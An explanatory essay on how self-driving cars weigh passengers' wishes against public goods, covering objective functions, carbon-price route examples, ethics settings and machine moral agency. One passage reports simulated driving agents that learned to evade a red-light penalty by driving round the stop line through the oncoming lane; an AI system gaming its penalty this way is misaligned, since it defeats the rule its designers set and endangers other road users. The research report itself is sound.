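# Should self-driving cars serve the public good over their passengers' wishes?

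## How a driving system trades its passengers' wishes against other people's interests

The software in a self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates. It also makes the small choices that human drivers make without much thought, such as how fast to approach a crossing, how much room to leave a cyclist and which street to take. In many of these choices, the interests of the people in the car conflict with those of people outside it. Suppose a car can cross town on a residential street that runs past a primary school or on a main road that takes three minutes longer. The passenger would arrive sooner by the residential street, but the main road is better for the children at the school gate and for the street's residents, who get less noise and exhaust.

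Economists use the word externality for a harm or benefit of a trip that falls on people who did not choose it. The danger to the children and the carbon dioxide from the exhaust are both externalities. The passenger pays for neither, so a car that follows only passenger preference (what the people inside want from the trip, such as speed, comfort or a certain route) will usually take the faster street. A designer may instead want the car to serve a social goal, one that mainly benefits people outside the car, such as lower emissions or safer streets. Somebody then has to decide in advance how much of the passenger's time a given amount of safety or clean air is worth, and express that decision in a form a computer can use.

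### Who can give the car orders

How much say a passenger has depends on the kind of car. Driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human supervises and remains responsible. That human can press the accelerator or take the wheel at any moment, so the software's priorities apply only while the driver accepts them. An automated driving system does all the driving within stated limits, such as certain roads or weather, with no human supervising, so the software's priorities determine how the car behaves.

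Passengers' say over how a car drives also depends on who owns it. Someone who buys a car with an automated driving system will probably expect some say in how fast it drives. A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, belongs to a company. The rider names a destination and can ask to get out, but the company decides how the car drives and can refuse to offer a faster setting. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, noted that every autonomous vehicle they knew of had an emergency switch that returned control to the driver. Such a switch lets a human override the system, but a robotaxi carrying only passengers has no driver to take over.

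### The objective function

Planning software commonly works by generating many candidate paths for the next few seconds, scoring each one, following the best and then starting again. The scoring formula is the objective function. A simple version adds up everything the designers care about, with a weight on each item:

cost = *a* × trip time + *b* × occupants' risk + *c* × other people's risk + *d* × emissions

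The software picks the option with the lowest cost. The first two terms cover what passengers want, and the last two cover effects on other people. Risk here usually means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The weights determine how much of one thing the car will give up for another. For example, *d* divided by *a* is the number of minutes it will give up to avoid emitting a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Leaving a term out has the same effect as setting its weight to zero. If *d* is zero and the other terms are equal, the car will emit any amount of carbon dioxide to save a second.

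Gerdes and Thornton show how weights affect driving, using a car that only has to follow a lane. Its formula has two terms, one for straying from the desired path and one for moving the steering wheel. Putting more weight on steering makes the car's corrections gentler but lets it drift a little from the path. They suggest that an automated taxi might put more weight on its passengers' comfort, while an ambulance might keep a wider margin around pedestrians.

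The same manoeuvre can be safe for one party and alarming or dangerous for another. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner with three settings for whose risk counts. The egoistic setting counts only the risk from the car's own perspective, the altruistic setting counts only the risk from other road users' perspectives, and the collective setting averages the two. At a simulated T-junction, the car turned left before another vehicle arrived under the egoistic setting, but waited under the other two. Over 683 simulated scenarios, the collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% compared with the egoistic one, and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic setting had the worst overall risk because it put the car in considerably more danger without consistently making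 others much safer than the collective setting did. Ignoring the passengers' risk is therefore not necessarily better for the public. The other vehicles in these simulations did not react to the car, as real drivers would.

Formulas in common research use are narrower than the four-term version above. *NAVSIM*, a benchmark for driving software, takes its score from a planner that ranks its own candidate paths in the same way. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the software first earns marks between 0 and 1 on several counts, and the benchmark then combines them:

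score = no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (5 × time-to-collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

The first two items act as gates, so a path that leaves the road scores zero however quick and comfortable it is. Among paths that pass the gates, progress along the route counts as much as keeping a safe time margin from a collision, and comfort counts for less than half as much as either. *ReactDrive* (2026), which describes a new driving model, still reports its results with these default weights. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) sets out an extended version of the score that adds gates for traffic lights and driving direction, but neither version has a term for emissions. Other people's safety affects the score only through collisions and near-collisions, regardless of who would be hurt.

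Some systems learn to drive by trial and error in simulation, where they receive rewards and penalties. The weights on these rewards and penalties affect how the system drives by shaping what it learns in training. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a network on a map of Tartu in Estonia and gave each simulated car its own randomly drawn penalties. Cars with a low collision penalty crashed far more often. Pairs in which both cars had a collision penalty below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, made up 1% of all pairs on the road but accounted for 8% of collisions.

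In the same experiment, a penalty for running red lights did not always prevent it. The trainers penalised cars for crossing a stop line on red, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars learned to drive round it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in a standard test and found that about 16% were of this kind. They had also included no reward for giving way to pedestrians, and the car stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing in only 39% of their test cases.

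### Limits, weights and defaults

A designer who wants the car to serve a social goal can program that goal as a fixed limit, a weight, or a default that the passenger can change.

A fixed limit rules options out before the system scores the rest. The car may not use the school street when children are arriving, whatever the passenger would gain. Gerdes and Thornton favour limits for avoiding collisions. Forbidding a collision is simpler than giving it a million times the weight of a jerk of the steering wheel. Weights of such different sizes can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme manoeuvres.

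But limits can't all be absolute, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) set a maximum acceptable risk above zero, which the car may exceed only when it has no better option. If overtaking a cyclist would be too risky, the car stays behind. The researchers point out that authorities already do something similar with urban speed limits, which implicitly weigh risk against traffic flow. Rigid limits can also leave a car stuck. In one of Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, an obstacle blocks the lane and the software treats both lane boundaries as uncrossable, so the car stops and stays there, blocking the traffic behind it.

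Rules that restrict a self-driving car can delay its passengers much more on some trips than on others. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) simulated a car crossing a small city and measured the extra time its rules added, which they call the "price of morality". A ban on speeding lengthened three test trips by between 15 and 20%. A stricter set of rules, which made the car slow down among pedestrians and avoid highways, the school and the college, lengthened the same trips by 41%, 94% and 30%. The unrestricted car drove at 10 miles an hour over the limit, so part of the extra time is time that no passenger had a legal right to save.

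A weight avoids this problem, because the social goal gives way when it would set back other goals too much. It suits rules that people already treat flexibly. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 specialists in automated driving about a car that is taking a commuter to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist going at half its speed. The other lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids crossing into it. The specialists consistently put safety first, but they were willing to relax the rule against crossing the line. Gerdes and Thornton similarly treat collision avoidance as a limit and traffic rules as weights.

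The drawback of weights is that their effects are hard to predict. Svegliato and colleagues asked seven planning and robotics experts to make a car obey a rule about speed near pedestrians, once by adjusting the car's reward formula and once by writing the rule as a separate constraint. Every car with the constraint met the rule without wasting time. Most of the cars with adjusted rewards either broke the rule too often or drove more slowly than it required. Adjusting the rewards also took longer, an average of 45 minutes compared with 24 for writing the constraint. The evidence is weak because the study had only seven participants and they used the researchers' own tool, but it is consistent with the behaviour of the Tartu cars that drove round the stop line.

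With a default, the car takes the main road unless the passenger chooses the school street. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) imagines a passenger who is late for a meeting and adjusts how the car drives, perhaps for a fee. A default restricts passengers the least, but it protects the children only as long as most passengers leave it alone. Designers can combine the methods, for instance by letting passengers adjust a weight within a fixed limit. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights in their formula to a social consensus, with some room for individual choice. Philosophers disagree about who should have the authority to set them.

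### What a carbon price would do to a route

The figures in this example are illustrative. Route A, the street past the school, is three minutes faster than the main road. The passenger values each minute at $0.30, so the saving is worth $0.90. Route A also emits 0.4 kg more carbon dioxide because of its speed humps and stop signs. If the designers price carbon at $200 a tonne, the extra emissions cost only $0.08, so the car takes route A. Carbon alone would change the route only if its price exceeded $2,250 a tonne.

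Suppose route A saves only 20 seconds, worth $0.10. The car will then take the main road if the carbon price is above $250 a tonne. At $200 a tonne, the break-even delay is 16 seconds.

These small amounts become large enough to matter when added up across a fleet. If its cars give up ten seconds on each of 100,000 such trips a day, passengers lose time worth $5,000 and the fleet avoids emitting 40 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a benefit worth $8,000. Avoiding the same 40 tonnes through three-minute detours would take $90,000 worth of passengers' time. Small concessions repeated across a fleet are therefore much easier to justify than large ones on single trips. The size of the fleet does not change the ratio of cost to benefit, which depends on how much carbon each lost second saves.

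The main objections to driving past a school are danger and noise, not carbon. In the three-minute version, they would have to be valued at more than $0.82 a trip for the system to choose the main road. A designer who does not want to put a price on risk to children can set a fixed limit for that street and still use a weight for carbon.

### Everyday choices and crash dilemmas

Much of the public argument about self-driving cars has concerned a different sort of choice, in which a crash is unavoidable and the car must select whom to harm. Philosophers call these dilemmas trolley cases, after a thought experiment about a runaway tram. In a standard example from Himmelreich, a person appears in front of a car at a tunnel, and the car can either run the person over or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. On his definition, the collision must be unavoidable, there must be a choice over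 who suffers, and the outcome of each action must be certain.

Real driving seldom meets all of these conditions at once. Himmelreich suspects that a car going fast enough to make its passenger's death against a wall certain would often be going too fast for any meaningful choice. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects that driving software makes a long sequence of choices on uncertain information, so there may be no single moment at which it determines who is harmed. She would rather ask the engineers about the objectives they gave the software. Gerdes and Thornton point out that milder conflicts, such as whether to cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident, are far more common.

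Scale is the stronger reason to pay attention to everyday driving. How one reasonable driver approaches a crossing makes little difference to a country's roads, but a company's software applies the same approach in every car that runs it, at every crossing. Over millions of approaches, braking slightly later can cause extra injuries, and accelerating slightly harder can measurably increase carbon dioxide emissions and tyre wear. These harms affect people who will never be involved in a crash dilemma.

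Designers still cannot ignore the dilemmas. Himmelreich himself rejects the argument that they are too rare to matter, because over enough driving some will occur, and the software will do something when they do. Gerdes and Thornton propose that the car should give priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. To follow this ranking, the car only has to identify roughly what is in the road. It does not try to calculate who would be hurt worst.

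## Philosophical arguments over who should set a car's priorities

Gerdes and Thornton's ranking would put pedestrians ahead of vehicles in every car that used it, even if the owner disagreed. Some philosophers want the law to impose such a rule on everyone. Others would leave the choice to the passenger, and at least one would forbid cars from choosing between lives. Most argue from unavoidable-crash dilemmas, where the conflict is easiest to see. Their reasons also apply to everyday matters such as how fast a car approaches a crossing, though not always as strongly.

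### Protecting other people and protecting the passenger

A self-driving car might refuse to speed past a school gate, to protect the children, or refuse to set off until its lone passenger has fastened a seat belt, to protect that passenger. Philosophers call the seat-belt case paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. Paternalism is harder to defend than protecting other people, because an adult who endangers nobody else can reasonably question the designer's right to interfere.

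The case for lower emissions, less noise and safer streets for pedestrians rests on preventing harm to others. So does the case for less congestion, although the passengers in each car are also delayed by the traffic they add to. A rule that keeps a car off an empty mountain road in fog, where only its occupant could be hurt, is paternalistic. Driving slowly in town protects both the passenger and other people, so a passenger's willingness to risk his own safety answers only part of the case for it.

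In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey base their argument only on harm to others. They think people may take extra risks themselves for the pleasure of driving, for instance on a race track, but may not impose those risks on others on a public road. Their principle does not even require motorcyclists to choose something safer for their own sake.

Critics sometimes use the word "paternalism" more loosely. According to Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, a German government ethics commission objected in 2017 that it would be paternalistic for a state to prescribe the "correct" choice in life-and-death situations. But a rule that sacrifices a passenger to save three pedestrians is hardly for that passenger's own good. The commission's real objection is to the state's authority to take a moral decision away from the individual, and showing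 that the rule protects other people does not fully answer it.

### One setting for every car

A personal ethics setting lets the passenger or owner choose how the car weighs their interests against other people's. Under a mandatory ethics setting, the law fixes one weighting for all cars. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 for a mandatory setting that minimises harm to everyone affected. They claimed that this setting would serve the interests even of the people a car might sacrifice.

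They compare personal settings to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on their argument, uses the example of Johanna, a road user who in effect plays this game against everyone else in traffic. The illustrative figures below show her yearly risk of dying on the road, in deaths per million people.

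| Johanna's car | All other cars minimise total harm | All other cars favour their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises total harm | 3 | 6 |
| Favours Johanna | 2 | 5 |

Choosing the selfish setting cuts Johanna's yearly risk of death from 3 in a million to 2 if the other cars minimise harm, and from 6 to 5 if they use the selfish setting too. Everyone else has the same incentive, but if they all choose the selfish setting, each person's risk is 5 in a million instead of 3. In a country of 60 million people, that means 300 deaths a year instead of 180.

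If the risks rise steadily as selfish cars spread, each person who switches to the selfish setting lowers her own risk by one in a million and adds three in a million to the combined risk of everybody else. No single victim could notice the increase. Promising Johanna that others won't switch doesn't remove her reason to do so, because the selfish setting still lowers her risk by the same amount.

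Under a law, Johanna can no longer have a selfish car among considerate ones. Her options are 3 for everyone or 5 for everyone, and she prefers 3. The mandate therefore need not be paternalistic, because it serves her interests as she sees them and gives her a result that she wants but cannot get alone.

Gogoll and Müller explain the difference in deaths with an example, outlined by Pan, of three people in two cars. One car carries two people, the other carries one, and a crash will kill everyone in one of the cars. If both cars minimise deaths, they always save the pair and one person dies. If each car protects its own occupants, and either is equally likely to decide the outcome, one person dies half the time and two die the other half, an average of 1.5 deaths. Someone equally likely to be in any of the three seats has a one-in-three chance of dying under the first rule and a one-in-two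 chance under the second.

### When the mandate is not in everyone's interest

That calculation depends on nobody knowing which seat they will occupy, but a woman who always travels alone does know. In the three-person example, she dies every time under the minimising rule but has an even chance of surviving under selfish settings, so she has a good reason to oppose the mandate. Pedestrians also differ from Johanna, because someone who never rides in a car has no setting to choose and gains from the mandate without giving anything up.

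A defender of the mandate can reply that most people often switch roles on the road. Someone who commutes alone also drives her family at the weekend and walks at lunchtime, so her average risk over the years matters more than her risk on any one trip. This reply depends on how people actually travel, so it applies to some people more than others.

The table also leaves out any reason Johanna might have to cooperate, such as her conscience or a higher insurance premium for the selfish setting. Suppose she would pay $10 a year to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. A surcharge above $10 would then make her give up the selfish setting, and a surcharge of $30 would match the harm she does to others, valued at the same rate. A surcharge might therefore achieve much of what a mandate would while leaving the choice with her.

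Gogoll and Müller expect that conscience will not keep people on the moral setting. On Bracanović's account of their argument, people who start with that setting will see that selfish drivers are taking advantage of them, and will eventually switch. That would be likely if the moral setting doubled a person's risk, but it is less obvious if the setting raised it from 5 to 6 in a million, a difference few people would ever perceive.

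Finally, the mandate needs an agreed definition of harm. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a car that has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian if it goes straight and a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by if it swerves. Going straight means 0.9 expected deaths and swerving means 1.8, so a car that minimises expected deaths goes straight. But a car that follows an approach inspired by the philosopher John Rawls does the best it can for whoever is worst off, so it swerves, which lowers the highest risk anyone faces from 90% to 60%.

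Contissa and colleagues find the swerve counterintuitive. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people would have a 45% chance of dying if the car swerved and a 22.5% chance if it went straight. Others may think it unfair that one person bears nearly all the risk if the car goes straight. A government that requires cars to "minimise harm" has to take a side in this dispute, and in others about how to compare injuries with deaths or whether age should count.

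In everyday driving, the incentives are much the same. Each passenger gains by ignoring externalities such as exhaust, which everyone then breathes. But people may find it even harder to agree on what to minimise, since they must also decide how many minutes of delay to accept to avoid one injury.

### The vaccination analogy

Bhargava and Berkey would let the state go further and ban the sale of new human-driven cars for public roads, provided that automated cars are as easy to obtain, cost about the same, serve people's purposes equally well and impose less risk on others. They have in mind cars that can drive anywhere without human attention.

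Their argument begins with drunk driving, which they think is wrong because it puts other people at much greater risk when the driver could get home another way without much expense or trouble. Once the four conditions hold, a sober driver will be in the same position, because a safer alternative will work just as well. They suggest that even a 5 or 10% increase in the risk of death or serious injury is enough to count when it is imposed on a large population.

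Bhargava and Berkey justify compulsion by comparing it to vaccination. People who refuse a vaccine can infect others, and they also weaken the community's herd immunity. Automated cars may offer a similar collective benefit, because they can coordinate better as more of them share the road. Bhargava and Berkey cite estimates that automated cars would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States at a 10% share of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. Each extra percentage point would thus save about 210 lives a year between 10% and 50%, and about 300 between 50% and 90%. These figures are forecasts, and the argument for compulsion is weaker if the actual safety gains are smaller.

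Bhargava and Berkey argue that a ban on new human-driven cars avoids two objections to compulsory vaccination. Some people oppose vaccination mandates because they impose a new risk, however small, and intrude on people's bodies. Under the ban, passengers would face less of the same risk they already face as drivers, and nobody would touch them. Bhargava and Berkey propose a gradual change to address the objection that many people could not afford a new car. People could keep driving used cars for a time, and until automated cars became as cheap as ordinary ones, governments could speed up the change with tax credits or by buying back old vehicles.

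They deal more quickly with people who love driving. They say that giving up this pleasure is a modest sacrifice, and that nobody would excuse a drunk driver because he enjoyed the drink. That is a fair answer about pleasure, but someone who values driving as a form of independence may feel that it understates the loss.

The argument is only that people should accept modest burdens to spare others a significantly greater risk. That would support designing cars to give up ten seconds at a crossing. It gives much less support to rules as burdensome as those that nearly doubled the length of one of Svegliato and colleagues' simulated trips, unless the danger those rules prevented was large enough to justify them on other grounds.

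### Fair shares of risk

Even if automated cars make the roads safer overall, the benefit may go mostly to the people inside them. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey considers the years when automated and human-driven cars share the road, and imagines an automated car that meets a bus in its lane on a cliff road. If the car keeps going, there is about a 90% chance that the bus will go over the edge, killing all 31 people aboard, which amounts to roughly 28 expected deaths. Driving into the rock wall instead carries about a 10% chance of killing the car's single occupant, so a car that always favours its occupant would keep going.

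The early owners of automated cars will probably be richer than average. Berkey argues that if their cars consistently shift danger onto others, wealthy people will be buying safety partly by endangering people who cannot afford the same protection. He proposes that makers spread risk as equally as possible among everyone vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason to do otherwise. He counts reducing total harm as such a reason and gives it priority over equality.

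He doesn't expect the two aims to clash often, because people seldom know which side of a dangerous encounter they will be on. An exception would be someone who regularly drives a road in only one direction, if minimising harm there usually meant hitting the traffic going that way.

One might object that carmakers already sell large sport utility vehicles, which protect their occupants and endanger people in smaller cars. Berkey replies that this is troubling too, and that people overlook it because making a product safer for its buyer seldom harms anyone else. Another objection is that automated cars that favor their passengers could still leave everyone safer than today. Berkey agrees that such cars would be better than no improvement, but doubts that those are the only options, since buyers might accept an impartial car once they learned that it was much safer than driving themselves.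 Surveys suggest that many people would rather ride in a car that protects them, so his reply depends on whether information can change their minds.

The argument from wealth would weaken if automated rides became cheap. Berkey accepts that if everyone could afford the safer car, those who still chose to drive could fairly bear more of the risk. Pedestrians would keep their claim, because they endanger almost nobody. He thinks it may even be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian to protect several occupants, even if that would minimise deaths. His reasoning fits the school street, where the children have done nothing to create the danger and the passenger gains from the trip that creates it.

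Berkey argues that no firm may be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants, but that once one firm has done so, it is probably permissible for others to follow. He reasons that customers who want a selfish car will then buy one from somebody, so a firm that refuses to sell one changes nothing. That is true only if every customer it turns away buys a selfish car elsewhere. If some would have settled for an impartial one, selling them a selfish car still adds to other people's risk. Berkey would prefer a legal requirement, which would remove the temptation for all firms at once.

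### The dial and the knob

The philosopher Jason Millar describes technology as a moral proxy, meaning that a device acts in place of a person when it carries out a moral choice. He holds that this person should be the user or owner rather than the designer. Contissa and colleagues quote him as saying that designers should try to build in options "allowing the choice to be left to the user". On this view, an engineer who decides in advance that a car will sacrifice its passenger has made a decision that belonged to the user or owner.

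Contissa and colleagues turn this idea into a control they call the ethical knob. It has an altruistic mode that favours other people, an impartial mode, and an egoistic mode that favours the passengers. In a continuous version, the passenger gives their own life a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and other people's lives get the weight 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and picks the action with the smaller result.

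Suppose a passenger sets *x* to 0.6. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the danger to the pedestrian falls to 70%, going straight scores 0.28, so the car goes straight. An impartial car would still swerve, because 50% is less than 70%.

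More extreme settings produce results that few people would defend. If *x* is above about 0.91, the passenger's life counts for more than ten times as much as a pedestrian's, so the car will kill the pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues therefore want the law to limit how selfish a setting can be, and they expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings within the limit.

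Contissa and colleagues' case for the knob is partly legal. Many legal systems may excuse a driver who saves their own life at a stranger's expense, but a programmer who is in no danger has a much weaker claim to that excuse. The knob gives the choice back to the person in danger. In their proposal, it has no effect when only people outside the car are at risk. If the car must then hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, it minimises deaths. A passenger who wants to take the school street to save three minutes is not in mortal danger, so the same reasoning gives them no special right to decide how much danger the children should face.

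Manufacturers have their own motive for offering such a control, since it seems to shift blame to the customer. Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, points out that a carmaker could be blamed whatever it did. If its car swerves to save five people, the company has killed a sixth, and if the car stays on course, the company has ignored the five. But Lin argues that a maker offering a setting that leads to illegal behaviour is itself liable, along with the customer who selects it. Contissa and colleagues accept this, and it is one reason for limiting the control's range. Limiting the range does not let makers avoid the moral question altogether, since somebody still has to decide where the limits are.

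A more basic difficulty for Millar is that the pedestrian has no say in the car's settings. If respect for autonomy means that people should decide about risks to their own lives, it supports both the passenger and the pedestrian, so autonomy alone cannot settle whose wishes the car should follow.

### Left turns and legitimate authority

In *Ethics of Technology Needs More Political Philosophy*, published in Communications of the ACM, Himmelreich gives an example that involves no dilemma, in which a car is approaching a left turn across oncoming traffic in a country that drives on the right. The car can go through a gap, or it can avoid the turn by driving round the block, which is safer but takes longer.

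Suppose a fleet makes a million such turns a day, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of injuring someone. The turns would injure about 37 people a year. If going round the block instead takes an extra minute and carries no risk of its own, avoiding one injury would take ten million minutes, or about 19 years, of passengers' time. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worth it.

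Himmelreich doubts that either moral theory or surveys can settle such a question. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, would probably favour the left turn if quicker trips made people happier overall. But philosophers do not agree that utilitarianism is correct, and even a correct theory would not give its supporters the right to impose it on everyone. Data about drivers can reflect biases that a designer should not copy into a machine, since drivers' willingness to stop at a crossing can depend on the pedestrian's race, age or gender.

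He thinks political philosophy can do better because it starts from reasonable disagreement. People with different experiences can weigh safety against time differently without being foolish. Political philosophy also gives weight to individual agency, so it leaves people some room to act on their own judgement even when others think they are mistaken. It also addresses who has legitimate authority to decide. Even if everyone agreed that eating meat was wrong, he says, a private company might still have no right to regulate it. The same doubt applies to a company that decides for a whole city how much risk its cars may take.

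He proposes letting passengers set at least some of the driving parameters themselves. This could be done with a dial that adjusts how readily the car makes left turns, or how large a gap it waits for. Unlike the knob, the dial would affect ordinary trips.

Gogoll and Müller start from similar moral disagreement but reach the opposite conclusion. They would say that a dial brings back Johanna's problem, because each passenger could save time by choosing smaller gaps and leave other people to bear part of the risk. Himmelreich's own principles suggest an answer. If legitimate authority matters, a passenger has no more right than a company to decide alone how much danger an oncoming motorcyclist should face. A dial is easiest to justify when its effects fall on the passenger, as with gentler acceleration on an empty road. When they fall on others, it needs limits that those people have helped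 set.

Himmelreich does leave a large role for public decisions. He says companies should democratise choices that affect basic goods such as safety, for instance through government regulation or public consultation. In an article about everyday driving, he writes that these questions concern everyone in a city or society, which must therefore agree on the answers. He also worries about problems that no setting inside a car could solve. In Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, an interview on a political philosophy blog, he warns that self-driving cars could undermine public transport and make it more expensive.

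### Cars with no ethics setting

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings, and would forbid any programmed rule that selects one human life over another. He argues that personal settings would mostly be selfish, so passengers would be using other people merely as a means to their own survival, and that these settings would lead to more deaths. He concedes that a mandatory setting would save the most lives, but argues that the state would then be using people merely as a means and taking over their moral decisions.

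Bracanović adds an argument aimed at utilitarians, who might otherwise welcome the mandate. Suppose five hospital patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man arrives for routine tests. Killing him would save all five, yet most utilitarians oppose it, partly because it would make everyone afraid of hospitals. Bracanović thinks that cars programmed to sacrifice the smaller group would spread a similar fear, because anyone might die for crossing the wrong street at the wrong moment.

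One reply is that people already live with the risk of random death on the roads without much terror, and a mandate would make such deaths rarer. Bracanović answers that a lottery that killed healthy people for their organs could also improve everyone's chances of survival, and people would still find it horrifying. He has a point when a car would turn towards a bystander who was in no danger. The comparison is weaker when everyone involved is already in the path of the crash, because the car is then not endangering anyone who was safe. How frightened people would be is an empirical question, which he says he is not trying to answer.

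His claim that cars without settings would save fewer lives than the mandate but more than selfish cars also rests on reasoning rather than measurement. It seems plausible, since a car that isn't instructed to protect its occupants regardless of the harm to others should do less damage than one that is, but the result would depend on what the car did instead.

The main practical difficulty with Bracanović's ban is that a car with no rule for choosing between lives still has to brake, hold its lane or swerve, and each of these puts different people at risk. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that cars also distribute risk among road users in regular traffic, whether or not anyone explicitly programs them to, and that a simple rule such as "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the problem. A car that leaves a cyclist less room to stay further from a lorry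 moves some risk from its passengers to the cyclist. The ban could still keep cars from counting heads or comparing ages in a crash, but it offers no guidance on how much room to leave the cyclist.

### What a passenger's autonomy includes

Both sides appeal to autonomy but often mean different things by it. *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) distinguishes autonomy as control over driving, as the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility, and as a say in transport policy.

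Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that control over manoeuvres such as overtaking and choosing a speed has moral value, because people express care or recklessness in how they drive. They can't do this when the car decides how much room to give a cyclist. Valuing this kind of autonomy is a reason to prefer partial automation, in which a human shares control with the system. A personal setting gives the passenger some indirect control over a fully automated car, but Santoni de Sio and Fossa doubt that this would be enough.

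The freedom to live as one chooses favours full automation instead. People who cannot drive because of disability or old age could travel alone in a fully automated car to work, to medical care, and to see their friends. They would gain nothing from a car that required them to take the wheel. Other passengers could read or sleep during the journey. Fossa (2022) had already described this conflict in *Autonomy and Automation*, and concluded that telling engineers to respect autonomy leaves them to guess which kind to respect.

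This distinction clarifies what a passenger loses when a car serves a social goal. A blind passenger whose car takes the main road instead of the school street loses three minutes but can still go where they like. A rule that made the car refuse the trip would restrict their freedom far more. Bhargava and Berkey's ban would likewise take control away from keen drivers but leave them able to travel. It could also give more choices to people who cannot drive, provided the new cars suited their needs and budgets.

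Everyone should have a say in transport policy, including people who never ride in the cars. Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that choices about crashes distribute harm in public space, which suggests that a body representing everybody, such as a parliament, should have the final authority rather than individual users. Passengers who disagree with its decision will still have had a part in making it, which partly answers the German commission's complaint about the state.

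But people can be consulted without having any influence. Santoni de Sio and Fossa recall an example from the social scientist David Collingridge, in which planners asked citizens for the best route for a new road but never asked whether they needed the road. Officials could make the same mistake with self-driving cars if they asked residents how slowly the cars should pass the school but never asked whether the cars should use that street at all.

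## Whether a car can be a moral agent

In principle, the car itself could decide how to treat other people, rather than passengers, companies or parliaments. It would detect the children outside the school, treat their safety as a reason to take the main road, and act on that reason. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. If no car can be a moral agent, a car's "values" are decisions that people made earlier, when they picked a weight or a set of training examples, and those people have to answer for them. If some car can be one, it could make part of the judgement itself and perhaps bear part of the blame.

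### Four grades of ethical machine

Most of the debate uses a scale devised by the philosopher James Moor, which he sets out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. The first kind is ethical impact agents, machines whose operation helps or harms someone. Even a watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually as safety features. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount, although nothing in its program represents honesty. Explicit ethical agents work from general principles, apply them to varied situations and resolve conflicts between them. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something), as adult humans normally do.

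Every car is at least an ethical impact agent, and one that brakes automatically for pedestrians is an implicit ethical agent. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen et al., 2019), the roboticist Alan Winfield wrote that the only explicit ethical agents were a few laboratory prototypes, none of them a real-world robot such as a self-driving car.

Research planners like those of Geisslinger and Tolksdorf, which weigh risks by a principle their designers chose on ethical grounds, are harder to classify. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, set a low bar for the third grade. They would include a car that swerves towards the fewest pedestrians because its program treats maximising happiness as right, and they think engineers could probably build a crude one now. But such a planner can't weigh anything its designers left out of the formula, or detect when the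 formula gives an appalling answer. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that the line between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and these planners are somewhere near that line.

### Agency without a mind

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a moral agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, but does not need a mind. As Formosa and Ryan apply these criteria, a machine must take in information from its surroundings, make ethical judgements without a human's help at that moment, and act on them in new situations. Floridi and Sanders also separated whether something is a moral agent from whether it deserves blame. On their view, people could call a car the source of a wrong, and then modify it or take it off the road, without supposing that it felt guilty.

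Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen took a more practical approach in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. They described a range of moral ability, from devices whose makers have settled every moral question in advance to human beings. Functional morality falls between the two and is the ability to pick out the morally important features of a situation and respond to them. They thought the most promising way to build it was to combine principles that programmers write with lessons that the machine learns from examples.

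Moor defends the same general idea by comparing ethics to chess. A chess program isn't conscious and has no free will, yet it plays well because it receives the right information and processes it properly. He asks why ethics should be different. Machines might even have an advantage, since nobody has to build them with the selfish temptations that humans must resist.

Critics think this changes the subject. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* objects that Floridi and Sanders give agency a narrower meaning than philosophers and lawyers normally do, without explaining why anyone should adopt it. Part of the dispute is about words. According to *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosopher Anthony Beavers would call anything a moral agent if it "does the right thing morally, however determined", and keep a separate term for a responsible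 moral agent. A well-designed car could meet the first description, but calling it a "moral agent" could mislead people into assuming that it can take the blame.

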